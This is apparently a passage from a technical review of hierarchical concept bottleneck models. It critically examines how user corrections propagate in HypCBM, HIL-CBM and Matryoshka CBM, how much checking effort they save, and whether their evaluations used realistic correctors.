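$$\phi(u_c, u_p) < \eta_{\text{text}}(\lVert u_p\rVert)\;\omega(u_p)$$

Here $\phi$ is the exterior angle, $\omega$ is the cone's half-aperture and $\eta_{\text{text}}$ is the widening factor. Uyterlinde and colleagues made this factor grow with the parent's norm because a fixed factor failed to capture children at different depths.

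If the factor follows the fitted line given earlier, the rule will miss many true children, because the line gives only the average widening they need. In the earlier example, "dog" lies just outside the widened cone, so suppressing "animal" would leave "dog" active, which is the contradiction the rule is meant to prevent.

The line also makes the limit nearly the same for general and specific concepts. At a norm of 0.3, the half-aperture is 57.5° and the limit is 104°, while at 0.5 the half-aperture drops to 30.4° but the limit is 107°. Cones this wide may contain unrelated concepts as well as descendants.

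To test the rule, Uyterlinde and colleagues simulated corrections on misclassified images. They chose an active concept that contributed strongly to the wrong answer but was absent from the image, then gradually lowered its activation. HypCBM switched to the correct class for 19% more images than the flat LF-CBM did. This gain is hard to judge without the underlying counts, since it could mean 119 corrected images instead of 100, or about 12 instead of 10.

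They also gave LF-CBM a version of the rule that used WordNet to find descendants, but this made no measurable difference. None of the concepts that contributed most to its errors had a valid child in WordNet. Uyterlinde and colleagues conclude that HypCBM finds implicit relations that WordNet lacks. Alternatively, HypCBM may be suppressing similar concepts that happen to support the same wrong answer. HypCBM also calculates activations differently from LF-CBM, so running HypCBM without the propagation rule would show how much the rule contributes.

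### Correcting the category

When HIL-CBM gets both the coarse category and the fine class wrong, a user can correct the category, and the model masks every class outside it. The fine classifier then chooses again from the remaining classes. Xie and colleagues show one photograph for which this produces the right answer. They argue that the benefit is hard to measure because it depends on the user's knowledge and choices.

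We can still calculate the mask's greatest possible benefit from the reported results. The mask can change an answer only if that answer lies outside the correct category, which happens in 12.2% of ImageNet photographs and 15.7% of bird photographs. If every new answer were right, accuracy would rise from 75.5% to 87.8% on ImageNet and from 75.4% to 91.0% on birds. About half of the ImageNet errors confuse two classes in the same category, so correcting the category can't fix them.

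Xie and colleagues correct this type of error by editing the classifier instead. In their example, the concept "a bell" led the model to mistake a bell tower for a church, so they reduced the weight from "a bell" to "church" and increased the weight to "bell tower". Unlike a correction to one image, this edit applies to all later images, and it could cause the model to mistake a church with a visible bell for a bell tower.

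### Checking the most useful concepts first

All these rules assume that the user knows which concept is wrong. In a flat model, finding it may mean checking the whole list. To reduce this work, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the concepts in a fixed order and train the model to answer from only the first 8, 16, 32 or more (*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*).

They choose each concept for what it adds to those already on the list. If $y$ is the answer and $S$ the set of concepts chosen so far, the next concept $c$ is the one with the highest value of

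$$I(c;y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} I(c;s)$$

Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The formula rewards concepts that help predict the answer and penalises those that repeat earlier ones. For example, after "red breast", "red chest" adds almost nothing, so "beak shape" is a better choice.

Chen and colleagues' method is named after Russian dolls because each shorter list of concepts is contained in the next longer one. Each list length has its own classifier, and a single run trains them all. They call the result a hierarchy, but the concepts aren't ordered from general to specific. The first two bird concepts are a perching-like shape and an orange bill, and neither gates the other.

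The claimed saving depends on how far down the list a person has to go. Suppose the lists double in length at each level, starting with 8 concepts. If $k_i$ is the length of the list at level $i$ and $P_i$ the probability that the person has to correct all of it before the answer is right, the expected number of checks is

$$E = \sum_i k_i P_i$$

Chen and colleagues assume that $P_i$ shrinks by at least a constant factor $\gamma$ from one level to the next. If $\gamma$ is one half, each list takes twice as many checks as the one before it but is needed half as often, so every level adds about the same number of checks to the expected total. Doubling the number of concepts adds only one level, so the expected total grows logarithmically with the number of concepts. The table shows the expected number of checks for three values of $\gamma$.

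| $\gamma$ | 128 concepts | 1,024 concepts | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 12 | Approaches a constant |
| 0.5 | 21 | 32 | Logarithmic |
| 0.9 | 44 | 192 | Nearly linear |

Logarithmic growth in the number of checks therefore depends on how often the longer lists are needed, and the ordering can't guarantee it. For the bird data, Chen and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at 0.9636. If this estimate applies to each doubling of the list's length, the number of checks would grow almost linearly, roughly as $K^{0.95}$ for $K$ concepts. If it applies to each additional concept, a person would have to check about 26 of the 112 on average. The fitted curve explains less than half of the variation, and one dataset can't show how the number of checks changes as the number of concepts grows.

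The theory also assumes that people stop correcting the model as soon as its answer is right. A simulation can follow this rule because the program has the correct answer to compare against. A person would have to know the answer already to tell when to stop, and then they would have no need to correct the model.

### How convincing the savings are

Correcting the first 32 bird concepts raised accuracy from 71.8% to 98.5%. Correcting only 16, with the classifier for that list length, raised it from 63.2% to 88.7%. The corrections came from labels, as in Koh and colleagues' original experiments. In Koh and colleagues' 112-concept version of the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same labels. If the new experiment used those labels, a correction could supply an attribute typical of the species but hidden in the photograph, which a person looking at the image couldn't do.

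On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy became almost perfect after three corrections. The task was to predict whether a portrait had the label "attractive", using the other attributes as concepts. But the published ranking contains all 40 attributes, with "attractive" ranked first. We can confirm that this concept is the same as the answer from the second concept's values. Its relevance to the answer and its overlap with "attractive" are both 0.0020, so its score is exactly zero. If the experiment used this ranking, the first correction gave the model the answer.

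The saving was much smaller on LAD, a dataset with a wide range of objects. With 256 concepts, accuracy began to recover only after about 125 corrections. That was earlier than with a random order, but few people would check 125 concepts for one image. On birds, ranking the concepts by the weights of an ordinary trained CBM worked almost as well, so most of the benefit may come from having any sensible order.

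A logically valid gate can save checks without assumptions about $\gamma$. In a flat model of the BI-RADS form, a radiologist would have to check for a mass and then check all twelve of its descriptors. With a gate, they could stop after confirming that there is no mass. If 10% of images contained a mass, the average would be 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.2 checks instead of 13.

### Who made the corrections

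The table shows what each model changes after a correction and where the corrections in its tests came from.

| Model | Correction | Automatic change | Source of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCEM | Confirm a child | Parent on, other positive children off | Dataset labels |
| HypCBM | Suppress a parent | Concepts in its widened cone off | Simulation |
| HIL-CBM | Correct the category | Classes outside it masked | Researchers, as an example |
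| Matryoshka CBM | Correct the first concepts on the list | None among the other concepts | Dataset labels |

None of these tests measured how well independent users find and correct errors. Hill and colleagues suggest a user study to find out whether more detailed corrections help people or merely add to their mental workload.

Simulated users also never make the mistakes a radiologist might. If the model overlooks a mass and the radiologist agrees, a hard gate removes all twelve descriptors, including any that might have made the radiologist look again. The radiologist's premature closure would then reinforce the model's error. Showing the strongest fine evidence even when the gate is closed would give the radiologist a reason to reconsider, but it would also produce more false findings to dismiss.
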